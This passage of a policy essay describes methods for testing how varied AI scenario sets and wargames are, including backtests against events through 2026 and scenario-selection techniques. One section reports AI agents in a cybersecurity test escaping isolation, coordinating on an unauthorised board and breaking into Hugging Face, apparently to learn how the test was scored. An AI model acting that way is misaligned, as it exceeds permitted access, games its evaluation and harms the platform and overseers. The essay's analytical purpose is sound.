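A ministry that has a wargame, or is thinking of buying one, can test how much the game's outcomes depend on its design. Before the first run, the ministry should write a one-page form listing the outcomes that matter for its plan. For the licensing plan, these might be who trained the strongest models, how much of that training the inspectors could see, whether governments signed an agreement and kept it, and whether anyone delayed a launch. Someone other than the facilitator should fill in the form straight after each run, even a dull one. The form should also record whether each important event came from a player's idea, a facilitator's prompt or the dice.

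The ministry then changes only one premise, ideally assigning players to the versions at random. It also has a second team design a game on the same question without seeing the first one, and run it with its own facilitator. It also runs the original game with a different kind of player, such as trade officials or people who have worked in China.

In this invented example, the ministry runs each version four times. The score, from 1 to 5, measures how much of the training of powerful models the inspectors could see at the end.

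| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Same game, but training is cheap | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| New designers and facilitator | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Original game, different players | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |

Scores within a row typically differ from their average by about 0.8, so two averages of four runs would typically differ by about 0.6 through luck alone. Cheap training lowers the average by 2.0, more than three times as much, so it almost certainly matters. The new designers' average is only 1.0 lower, which could be luck, so the ministry should run their game a few more times. Changing the players did not change the average, although four runs could miss a small effect.

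The ministry can also split the variation into differences between versions and differences between runs of the same version. The variance of the four averages is 0.92, but luck would produce about 0.17 of that, which leaves 0.75 for differences between versions. The variance between runs of the same version is 0.67, so the versions account for 53% of the total (0.75 ÷ 1.42). At 53%, by the formula for independent games, 43 runs of the original game would be worth about two runs of different designs.

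If most of the variation is between versions, the ministry will learn more from a new version than from another run. If most of it is between runs, repeating the game is worthwhile, as long as the variation doesn't all come from one dice roll at the end. If the scores barely vary, the rules may be forcing the outcome, and the designers should find out which rule is responsible.

The result depends on which versions the ministry tries, just as a diversity score depends on the choice of axes. If a team changes only the name of the leading company, its game will look robust. The team should choose which premises to change from someone else's list, and the questions that none of the published AI scenario sets varied are a good place to start.

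### Games that aim to train people

Many organisers would reply that they run games to train people, not to map what could happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching exercise, and Girven says the goal of RAND's series is preparedness, not prediction. Repeating the same game makes sense for training because each group is new to it, and the game can be useful without covering every possible outcome.

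The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that their players came to take very large changes from AI more seriously and became less confident that their own plans would work. They formed these impressions during the games and just afterwards, and are running a separate study with surveys and interviews. But there is no reason to doubt that a few hours of playing a government that can't keep up teaches people something they wouldn't learn from a report.

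The reply doesn't cover everything organisers do with the results, though. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game's other purpose is to explore possible futures. They recommend that governments start thinking early about nationalising AI companies, and say that running the games made them more worried about a war between great powers and more willing to accept China winning the race. Smith and colleagues use their exercises to suggest what the American government should invest in. These are conclusions about the world, so it matters whether another game would have led to different ones.

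If repeated games tend to end the same way, that matters for training too, because most players will probably attend only one. An official whose only experience of an AI treaty was watching somebody break it may expect the same in real negotiations, even if the organisers ran the game with 42 other groups. Playing a second game with different rules, in which the treaty has a fair chance of holding, might help.

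## Checking scenario sets against later events

In a backtest, planners compare an older scenario set with what has happened since. For example, oil soon cost more than in any of the scenarios in Shell's January 1973 book. Anyone can run a backtest once enough time has passed, and it can reveal a gap that no reader would have thought to look for.

### How to run a backtest

The first step is to find out when the scenarios were last changed, which may be long before they were published. GO-Science did the expert work behind its first set between April and September 2023 but published the scenarios in April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations gives April 2025 as the cut-off date for its set. DeepSeek released its cheap Chinese model in January 2025, so that release is a fair test of the GO-Science set but not of the Centre's, whose writers already knew about it.

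Someone other than the authors then lists the ten to twenty most important events since that date, before rereading the scenarios. Authors tend to remember the events they foresaw, and anyone who has just read the stories will look for events that match. Each event gets one of three marks:

- **Present**: it happens in at least one scenario.
- **Compatible**: it happens in none of them, but it could happen in at least one without changing the story.
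- **Contradicted**: it could not happen in any of them.

The share of surprises is the number of events the scenario set contradicts divided by the total number of events. A team can reduce this to zero by writing scenarios so loose that any event fits them. A reader can test for this by also writing down the opposite of each event and marking whether the set contradicts it. The share of opposites that the set allows measures how wide the set is.

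Suppose two scenario sets are checked against the same ten events. Set A fits all ten, but it would also have fitted all ten opposites. Set B fits eight of the events and would have fitted only three of the opposites, so it ruled out two things that happened and seven that didn't. Set A would have had a perfect score however the events turned out, so its score is very weak evidence of foresight.

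Set A may still be useful for planning, since planners often want a story on each side of a question. Its usefulness depends on why it is so wide. If the stories include most of the events and their opposites, they really differ, but if most are only compatible with the stories, the stories are probably vague.

### Emissions and the climate scenarios

Climate researchers have long compared scenarios with later events. In 2000, the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios based on four storylines. In *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* (2007), Raupach, Marland and colleagues found that emissions from fossil fuels and industry had grown by 1.1% a year in the 1990s but by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004. That was faster than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios, so the set had underestimated emissions growth. Much of the growth came from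 China, where coal use was rising sharply. Schweizer and Kriegler later found that the storylines under-represented futures with coal-powered growth.

The scenario makers replied in two papers. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2008) argued in *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?* that a few years of fast growth are weak evidence about the rest of a century. Manning, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), several of whom had worked on the scenarios, objected in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios* that critics had sometimes compared real emissions with averages over groups of scenarios. Emissions were within the range of the individual scenarios that climate modellers mostly used, and the recession had since brought them back towards the middle.

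Later sets erred the other way. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2021), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared newer scenarios that assumed no new climate policy with what happened from 2005 to 2017. Emissions were lower than projected, mainly because income per person grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed. Van Vuuren and others planning the next round of climate model runs have since dropped the old highest-emissions scenario as implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

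Based on the data available at the time, a critic in 2007 would have told the scenario makers to raise the top of their range, and a critic in 2021 would have told them to lower it. The 2007 critic would have had only four years of data, and a planner who followed that advice would have spent the next decade preparing for the wrong problem.

Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2021) compared four generations of IPCC scenarios with emissions from 1990 onwards, in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports*. The world total was close to the middle scenarios in every generation. But richer countries had followed something like the sustainability storylines, while the rest of the world looked more like the storylines of rapid growth or regional rivalry. The scenarios also matched renewable and nuclear energy less well. A backtest on the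 total alone would have rated the middle scenarios as accurate, even though none of them described the world that emerged. Van Vuuren helped to make several of the scenarios, so the assessment is detailed but not independent.

### The UK's 2023 scenarios against events

The British AI scenario sets are a good test case because GO-Science kept the old set online when it wrote the new one. The events below come from GO-Science's own 2026 account of what had changed. A proper backtest would need a list of events compiled by someone else, and another reader might mark some rows differently.

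| Event by mid-2026 | Mark for the 2023 set | Does the opposite also appear? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete software tasks lasting hours | Present in Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Yes, in AI Disappoints |
| A Chinese company trains a strong model cheaply, and China leads in downloadable models | Present in AI 'Wild West' | Yes, in Knife's Edge |
| The largest technology firms more than double their capital spending in two years | Compatible with Knife's Edge | Yes, in AI Disappoints |
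| ChatGPT reaches about 800 million weekly users | Present in Knife's Edge | Yes, in AI Disappoints |
| AI substantially raises the risk of severe misuse | Present in Unpredictable Advanced AI | Yes, in AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| The US government puts growth ahead of safety | Compatible with AI Disrupts the Workforce | Yes, in Knife's Edge |

The scenario set includes all six events, but it also includes the opposite of each, so it could not have failed this test. The many entries marked "present" show that the set covers a wide range because its scenarios tell different stories.

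GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) lists 15 turning points in 2025, grouped by the scenario they would lead to. In Wild West, authoritarian states begin selling advanced, competitively priced AI services abroad, which is a good description of what Chinese companies did that year. In AI Disappoints, investors pull out and cause a brief financial crisis, but outside funding for AI companies in fact rose by more than 200% in 2025, as GO-Science later reported. A score out of 15 would be meaningless because the turning points belong to different futures and could never all have come true.

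The set did worse on timing. In Knife's Edge, an AI system can work on one task for several days or weeks, but only as 2030 approaches. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, highly autonomous agents arrive in the late 2020s. According to METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, the best models could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and about 12 hours by February 2026, succeeding about half the time. GO-Science, which cites these figures, also cites early signs that the models could manage tasks lasting weeks. For software at least, the ability to work on long tasks was appearing years earlier than the most advanced 2023 scenarios had projected.

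The revised set deals with this by raising its lowest level of AI capability. GO-Science writes in an annex that AI is now unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", and it replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, where progress slows but AI still writes nearly all code. In 2023, Wild West scored 3 for capability, with realistic fake videos, cloned voices and text that nobody could identify as machine-made. Its successor, Open Frontier, scores only 1 even though its AI is much stronger.

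Other changes listed in the annex had less to do with events. When Knife's Edge became Take-Off, the office changed the scenario's safety score from 4 to 1, partly to include the themes of another scenario it was dropping. It raised the adoption score in the job-loss scenario from 3 to 5, because job losses on that scale would require a great many firms to use AI.

The one new scenario, Augmented Growth, wasn't a response to a surprise either. GO-Science says it added the scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and to show that AI systems could become much safer. It had deliberately left out favourable futures in 2023, so the addition corrects an earlier choice. No event between 2023 and 2026 had shown that a safe economic boom was possible, but a future can be plausible before any part of it has happened.

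An office that rewrites its scenarios every few years will always have a current set that fits the recent past, so only the old versions can be tested against later events.

### Whether the new low end has already failed

GO-Science published its second set of AI scenarios on 15 June 2026. In the two slower scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI systems in 2030 "remain limited at producing novel insights". By late November, AI had settled two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

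In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on the problem, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work. OpenAI denies the allegations about the proof's origin, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If Buckmaster is right, the main insight was partly human.

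A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

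In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt on the same hypothesis that still produced progress on a related problem. This was a fair description of what AI couldn't do in mathematics, but it went out of date in about three months. The British scenarios describe what AI won't be able to do in four years.

A good defence of the two scenarios is that they would lead you to expect the proofs. Their AI systems outperform experts in "verifiable domains", which the report's glossary defines as fields where a computer can check the answer automatically, including certain parts of mathematics. A Lean proof is a very clear example. AI developers can train systems on millions of such problems because they can score each attempt, which they can't do for a negotiation or a hospital reorganisation.

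I don't think the defence covers everything in the text. The slower scenarios list software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as the fields where AI outperforms experts, and only the two middle scenarios add mathematics. At the lowest point on the capability axis, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". You could say Claude supported Alpöge, but it is hard to describe the work of 10,000 agents over 88 hours as support.

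The sentence about novel insights is therefore wrong, at least for mathematics, but most of what makes the two scenarios useful still holds. In Slow Burn, people restrict what AI may do for legal, social and safety reasons, and few workers lose their jobs. A proof about prime numbers doesn't change that, so a health or employment official can still use Slow Burn after adding "outside fields where a computer can check the answer". But it won't work for a science ministry, because both slow scenarios now understate what AI already does in mathematics.

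If AI fully automated AI research, the low end of the scenario set would be empty, because in both slow scenarios AI only speeds up that research and progress slows after 2028. Some forecasters now expect full automation much sooner, but a backtest counts only events that have happened, so their forecasts don't count yet.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the proposed limits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's investigation (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test was scored.

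If the event is described broadly, as AI agents cooperating to break into computers without permission, the UK's 2026 set includes it. In that set's Open Frontier scenario, large numbers of rogue systems work together. The European set also includes it, in the Diplomacy scenario, where an AI system escapes. The OECD set doesn't address the event, so the two are compatible. The event fits the Canadian set badly, because only superintelligence escapes human control in that set.

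The marks change if the event is described more narrowly. In none of these sets do a leading company's own agents break out of a test that the company is running. The 2023 British set comes closest on motive. In GO-Science's scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pirate software and hijack computing power only to finish the tasks people gave them, but they are open-source tools used by the public. The difference matters to the ministry because its inspectors would license training and might not be watching a test that takes place between training and release.

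Whoever lists the events should settle the wording before looking at the scenarios, and include only the detail needed to tell whether an event would require changing the plan.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). No scenario in either British set has companies agreeing on such limits. The 2026 report comes closest in a table of shocks for testing plans, where GO-Science gives universal support for industry safety standards as an example of something "we don't expect to happen".

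The event is only a proposal so far, and companies could make proposals in any of the five scenarios, so the right mark is "compatible". If the companies signed an agreement and kept it, that would contradict Take-Off, in which they race. The event also concerns one of the five questions on which none of the published AI sets varied, so a reader could have found the gap before the event happened.

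### How people have graded Kokotajlo's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* described the coming years of AI year by year. It anticipated the spread of chatbots and of models that reason step by step. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date could take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.

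Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and was introducing Kokotajlo's next project, so he was a friendly judge, and he gave his impression without marking individual claims right or wrong. There is also a selection problem, because people reread this essay since it turned out well, and few go back to the 2021 essays that didn't.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains numbers, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave predictive accuracy as their goal. They published their own grading in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

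| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Taking the median of the individual predictions instead of averaging by category would have given 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. Coding ability had progressed at 66% of the pace on the project's published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace its model had implied.

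One favourable review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that AI's score on a test of operating a computer came one month later and three percentage points lower than forecast in *AI 2027*. Its author called the forecast remarkably accurate, but it looked only about five months ahead, so a one-month delay is about a fifth of the period. The independent *AI 2027 tracker* gives each prediction a status from "confirmed" to "not yet testable" and lists the evidence for and against it. AI agents collect the evidence, and the site's owner approves every change of status.

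The assessment has changed since. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 75%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI might be speeding up AI research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. In February they had graded the same kind of speed-up as behind schedule.

The change is based on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That implies AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end, AI's factor would be only about 1.2.

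Their forecasts have also swung. They moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in August. In November, all three said that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

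Grading like this measures how fast the world is moving along one path, but is much less useful for learning which other paths were open. In the story, the leading company's rivals were months behind it, while in reality the top American companies were nearly level. That difference could matter more to a regulator than whether a benchmark score was reached a month late, but it hardly affects the measured pace.

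### Why one history says little about coverage

One outcome may not be enough to tell how much a scenario set covers. Suppose a set covers either 30% or 60% of the plausible futures, all equally likely, and a planner considers the two coverage levels equally probable. If the set includes the future that occurs, the probability that it covers 60% rises only from 50% to 67% (0.6 ÷ 0.9). If the set misses that future, the probability falls to 36% (0.4 ÷ 1.1).

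A longer list of events helps less than it seems to, because the events share causes. DeepSeek's release, China's lead in downloadable models and the American turn towards growth are all part of the rivalry between the US and China. By the formula for independent wargames, if 30% of the variation is shared, 20 events provide about as much information as three independent ones (20 ÷ 6.7). Checking more AI scenario sets doesn't help much either, since sets written in 2025 and 2026 are all checked against the same few years. Comparing sets from different decades and on different subjects would provide events that share fewer causes.

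A scenario can be worth including even if it hasn't happened. Investors didn't abandon AI in 2025, but GO-Science was right to include a future in which they did, and it would have been reasonable for an official to prepare for it. A backtest also can't show that scenario writers missed a future that hasn't happened, however likely it was.

An event that contradicts every scenario is more informative than one that fits, because it shows that one of the fixed assumptions was wrong, and which one. The ministry can prepare by listing today, beside its five scenarios, the events that would contradict all of them, with cheap training at the top, and asking someone outside the team to check the list every six months.

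## Building a more varied set, and what that costs

The ministry can fill the gap it knows about by writing a scenario in which training is cheap. Finding gaps it doesn't know about is harder, because it means considering combinations that nobody on the team would have thought to write. Some methods for doing this need a few dozen judgements, while others need a computer model or a second team.

### Choosing combinations by calculation

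A handful of axes can leave hundreds or thousands of plausible combinations, far more than anyone can write up. Lord and colleagues describe software that searches for a small set of combinations that differ from one another as much as possible. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, has used it for regional scenarios about food security and environmental change. Seeve and Vilkkumaa instead look for the smallest set that includes every position on every axis, using combinations whose positions fit together well.

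In an invented example, the ministry takes three axes with three positions each, which makes 27 combinations. Its experts score every pair of positions from -2 (very hard to imagine together) to 2 (they go together naturally).

| | One company leads | A few lead | Many lead | Rivalry | Some cooperation | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Giant data centres** | 1 | 2 | -2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Rented servers** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
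| **Ordinary computers** | -2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | -1 | -2 |
| **One company leads** | | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **A few lead** | | | | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Many lead** | | | | 1 | 1 | -1 |

Each combination's total is the sum of the scores for its three pairs. Giant data centres, a few leading companies and rivalry get the highest total, 5 (2 + 1 + 2). Ordinary computers, one leading company and a treaty get the lowest, -4. If the team keeps only combinations with totals above zero, 15 remain.

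It takes at least three stories to include all nine positions, and many sets of three do so. Of these, Seeve and Vilkkumaa's rule picks the set whose weakest story has the highest total. The other approach picks the three stories that are furthest apart, counting steps between positions as before. Totals are in brackets.

| Most consistent set with every position | Set whose stories differ most |
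|---|---|
| Giant data centres, one leader, treaty (3) | Giant data centres, a few leaders, treaty (4) |
| Rented servers, a few leaders, some cooperation (3) | Rented servers, one leader, rivalry (2) |
| Ordinary computers, many leaders, rivalry (4) | Ordinary computers, many leaders, some cooperation (2) |

The stories in both sets are 4 steps apart on average, but the closest pair is 3 steps apart in the left-hand set and 4 in the right-hand one. The axes in the left-hand set also move together. As training gets cheaper, the number of leaders grows and cooperation declines, so if the plan fails in the last story, the ministry can't tell which of the three changes caused the failure. Consistency scores encourage this pattern because experts give high marks to combinations they expect to see. The right-hand set is less tidy and harder to write, because someone has to explain why one company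 leads when anyone can rent the servers.

Neither set includes a scenario with both cheap training and a treaty, because the experts scored that pair -2, reasoning that inspectors couldn't check compliance. Someone else might argue that cheap training would frighten governments into signing. Raising that score to 1 would bring back two of the rejected combinations. A team should change its most doubtful scores and see which rejected combinations return before it trusts the list.

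Seeve and Vilkkumaa tried their method in a 2017 project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps vital production and infrastructure going in a crisis. Ten factors with four positions each gave about a million combinations. Consultants scored 720 pairs of positions, the client's experts revised some of the scores, and a computer kept the 10,000 most consistent combinations. The method could have found four scenarios that included all 40 positions, but the client wanted five, and wanted some of them to include pairings that might not appear among the 10,000. The team therefore chose the five by hand, using a map that placed similar combinations close together.

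In informal feedback, participants liked keeping all ten factors instead of choosing two at the outset, but Seeve and Vilkkumaa did not compare the result with that of an ordinary workshop. They put the practical limit at 10 to 15 factors with four positions each. At one minute per judgement, the 720 scores would take 12 hours. Their method also checks only pairs, so it can miss three positions that are compatible two at a time but impossible together. Checking every group of three in the Finnish project would have taken 7,680 judgements. Aalto and colleagues reduce the work by treating the uncertainties as if they followed bell curves and choosing scenarios along the directions in which the futures vary most, which takes relatively few numerical judgements.

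### Cross-impact balances

A consistency score records whether two things can coexist. Cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006 and Schweizer and Kriegler used on the climate storylines, record how each influences the other. Experts judge every pair in both directions because influence may run only one way. For example, cheap training may attract many companies even if having many companies doesn't make training cheap. The method keeps a combination only if each axis is in the position that the others favour most.

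The combination of ordinary computers, a few leading companies and rivalry passed the consistency check with a total of 3. Suppose the experts decide that cheap training gives "many lead" 2 points and "a few lead" none, while rivalry gives "a few lead" 1 point because governments back national champions. "Many lead" then outscores "a few lead" by 2 to 1, so the method drops the combination.

That strictness suits a study of the next hundred years, because an unstable arrangement has time to collapse. Over the four years of a typical AI scenario, it can exclude important combinations. A few companies could easily stay ahead for years after training became cheap, and the licensing plan would have to work in the meantime. An AI team should therefore keep the combinations that narrowly fail and label them as unstable.

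The team can check its scores by applying the method to today's world. If the method rules that world out, either a score is wrong or present conditions are unlikely to last, and the team will want to know which.

The main drawback is that the method requires more judgements. The Finnish project would have needed 1,440 instead of 720. Abdelwahed and colleagues also point out that the method produces an end state without the events leading to it, so someone still has to work those out.

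### Scenario discovery

Both of these methods choose scenarios without looking at the ministry's plan, whereas scenario discovery, which RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, starts from the plan's failures. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) describe the steps. An analyst runs a computer model many times with different inputs and marks the runs that matter, such as those in which the plan fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple rule about the inputs that separates those runs from the rest. Guivarch and colleagues used the same approach to find their four families of high-emissions worlds.

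A good rule captures most of the failures, takes in few successes and is short enough to explain. (Researchers in this field call the share of failures captured "coverage", which differs from coverage in the sense used so far.)

The ministry could do a small version of this by hand. Suppose it checks its plan against all 27 combinations and finds 12 failures, made up of the nine with ordinary computers and the three with rented servers and many leading companies. The rule "ordinary computers" covers nine of the failures and no successes. The rule "anything cheaper than giant data centres" covers all 12 failures but also six successes. A minister would probably prefer to use the first rule in a speech and the second to decide what to monitor.

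ter Horst and colleagues compared three algorithms on artificial data, so that they knew the right answer in advance. PRIM, which dates from 1999, peels thin slices off the data until most of what remains is of interest. CART keeps cutting the data in two. HHCART(D), the newest, can cut at an angle. Each algorithm had to find a tilted rectangle and a barbell with blurred edges among 10,000 points.

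| Shape | Algorithm | Share of target points captured | Share of captured points that are targets | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1 |

HHCART(D) scores well, but its single barbell region takes four inequalities to describe, each combining both inputs. A rule that subtracts part of the fuel price from part of the growth rate is hard to explain to a minister. ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, partly because the analyst can choose how much to give up on one measure to gain on the other. They tested only two simple shapes, but a team that already uses PRIM has little reason to switch.

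A bigger obstacle is that AI policy has no trusted model to run, and any model would have fixed assumptions of its own. Skilled help may also be scarce. According to *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), introductory guidance is much easier to find than technical instructions for particular methods.

Teams that have a model can use it to search for varied scenarios as well as failures. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scenario search*, using a simple, classic model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Their method produced more diverse and plausible sets of scenarios than two-by-two matrices, archetypes or clustering. AI policy is much messier than that model, so the result may not carry over.

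### Polyscene's wars and factory closures

Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, builds stories out of events. An analyst lists possible events, what must be true before each one and what each one changes. The analyst also enters what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about and which outcome it expects. The program returns one story for each outcome it can reach within a set number of events, called the budget. It rejects a story if an actor does something for no reason, if the events are unrelated, or if it ends the way the organisation expected. It doesn't rank stories by likelihood, so familiar ones have no advantage.

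The researchers tested it from a starting date of 1 January 2021, using news data to set the relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. With a limit of five events, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one story. By 1 January 2026, three of those pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States, had not. Nor had any of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every story.

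Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time (66 of 3,003 possible choices). But a well-informed person in 2021 would also have beaten random guessing, since Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States in the starting data. The researchers also knew about the wars when they designed the program, although they tuned its reading of the news on data from 2020. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test.

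The program was less accurate about how the wars came about. In its story about Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support. In its story about Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first. Such errors hardly matter to a company that only wants to know whether its trade routes will close, but they would mislead a diplomat looking for a chance to intervene.

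The researchers ran a second test on shipping routes. For a European manufacturer that gets parts through the Suez Canal, the program returned three outcomes: the canal closed, ships diverted, or both. Container lines did divert ships from December 2023, but because of attacks on ships in the Red Sea, not a blockage as in the program's scenario. None of the outcomes included a production stoppage, but in January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts and materials were late.

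The program has an event for stopping a production line, but its rules first require a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is more than the event budget allows. Raising the budget to seven events still didn't produce a stoppage. The analyst's decision to count each late delivery as one event, however long the delay, therefore helped to exclude a future that actually happened. For the Panama Canal, the program couldn't reproduce the shipping company Maersk's switch to rail, because the analysts had not included a railway.

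An AI team would face both problems. If nobody enters "a small laboratory trains a strong model on ordinary computers" as a possible event, the exercise won't produce it, whatever the budget. The conflict test could also borrow its events from an existing catalogue of how countries treat one another, but an AI team would probably have to write its own.

### Separate teams, outsiders and the scenario nobody believes

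All these methods start from a list that people wrote, so it matters who writes it. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of thinking of cheap training. If three teams work separately, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 49% (1 - 0.8³). If they read each other's drafts first, that chance falls towards 20%. It also stays low if all three read the same newsletters, even if they work separately.

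The organiser should collect each team's axes before the teams meet and keep them all, merging only true duplicates. A vote would drop the axes that only one team thought of, which are the reason for having separate teams.

The evidence for using separate teams is indirect. In Persson and colleagues' study, two groups of managers from the same company agreed on four of seven themes, so splitting up similar people may not add much variety. Dong and Yakura found that people came up with more varied metaphors when working alone than after seeing an AI's ideas. Nobody seems to have compared the variety of AI scenario sets built by separate teams with that of sets built by one joint team.

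Outside participants probably help for the same reason, provided they have different backgrounds. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. It also recommends structured disagreement, so that decision-makers can see whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. These proposals are reasonable but untested. The Centre for Future Generations added an ending on its advisers' advice, but several of those advisers had written AI scenarios themselves, and none of the sets involved includes a story in which training is cheap.

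An easier remedy is to ask each expert privately for one scenario that they think is wrong but can't rule out. An expert on AI hardware might write about a world in which hardware stops mattering. This avoids the problem with the UK's vote among 13 combinations, in which a scenario needed supporters to survive. It can fail if experts choose scenarios that don't challenge their views, so the organiser should ask each expert which views they would have to change if their scenario came true. Dator's practice of assigning people a future they didn't choose is similar, but he reports no test of whether it produces more varied sets. Experts should also write down their probabilities first, because of the inflation that Tetlock found.

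### The case against maximising diversity

One good argument against all this effort is that people can hold only a few scenarios in mind. Seeve and Vilkkumaa accept this and aim for four or five. But the ministry can test its plan against more scenarios than it writes up. It could check the 15 surviving combinations in a day, at half an hour each, then turn three or four of them into stories. The limit still applies when users have to work through the stories themselves, as in a workshop or wargame, where a sixth scenario leaves less time for the other five.

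Critics also say that extreme combinations waste attention. The example above partly supports them, since the set whose stories differ most included two combinations with totals of only 2. A calculation that maximises only distance will always favour the edges of the table, and officials who read one absurd story may stop taking the others seriously. Checking plausibility first removes the worst cases, and so does ignoring axes that make no difference to the decision. After that, the objection holds only if someone can give a reason for calling a combination absurd, other than that nobody expects it.

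A more serious objection is that testing a plan requires futures in which it fails, rather than the widest range of futures. Five very different scenarios are no use if the licensing plan works in all of them. A ministry with one plan and little time should look for failures, starting with any it already suspects. But it can find failures only in the futures it examines, so it needs to search widely before choosing a few. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines the two aims in one calculation, which selects a few scenarios that both expose a policy's weaknesses and differ from one another. GO-Science couldn't choose by failure alone, because its scenarios serve many departments with different plans, and a future in which one plan fails may be harmless to another.

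Sarma and colleagues make the best case for concentrating on a single demanding scenario. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because they choose cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and that planners should beware of comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

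Preparing for one demanding scenario works when the easier cases need less of what the hard case needs. A hospital that can cope with 500 casualties can cope with 50. The approach fails when different futures need different things. If the ministry's demanding case is a race between giant data centres, it will train more inspectors, who will be no help when someone trains a dangerous model in an office. One demanding scenario may be enough if a smaller version of the response to it would be right in the other cases, and an official can check this for each case. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for a range of AI futures and to stay flexible.

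### A checklist for commissioning an AI exercise

1. Write down the decision, and at least three ways the plan could fail, before choosing a contractor.
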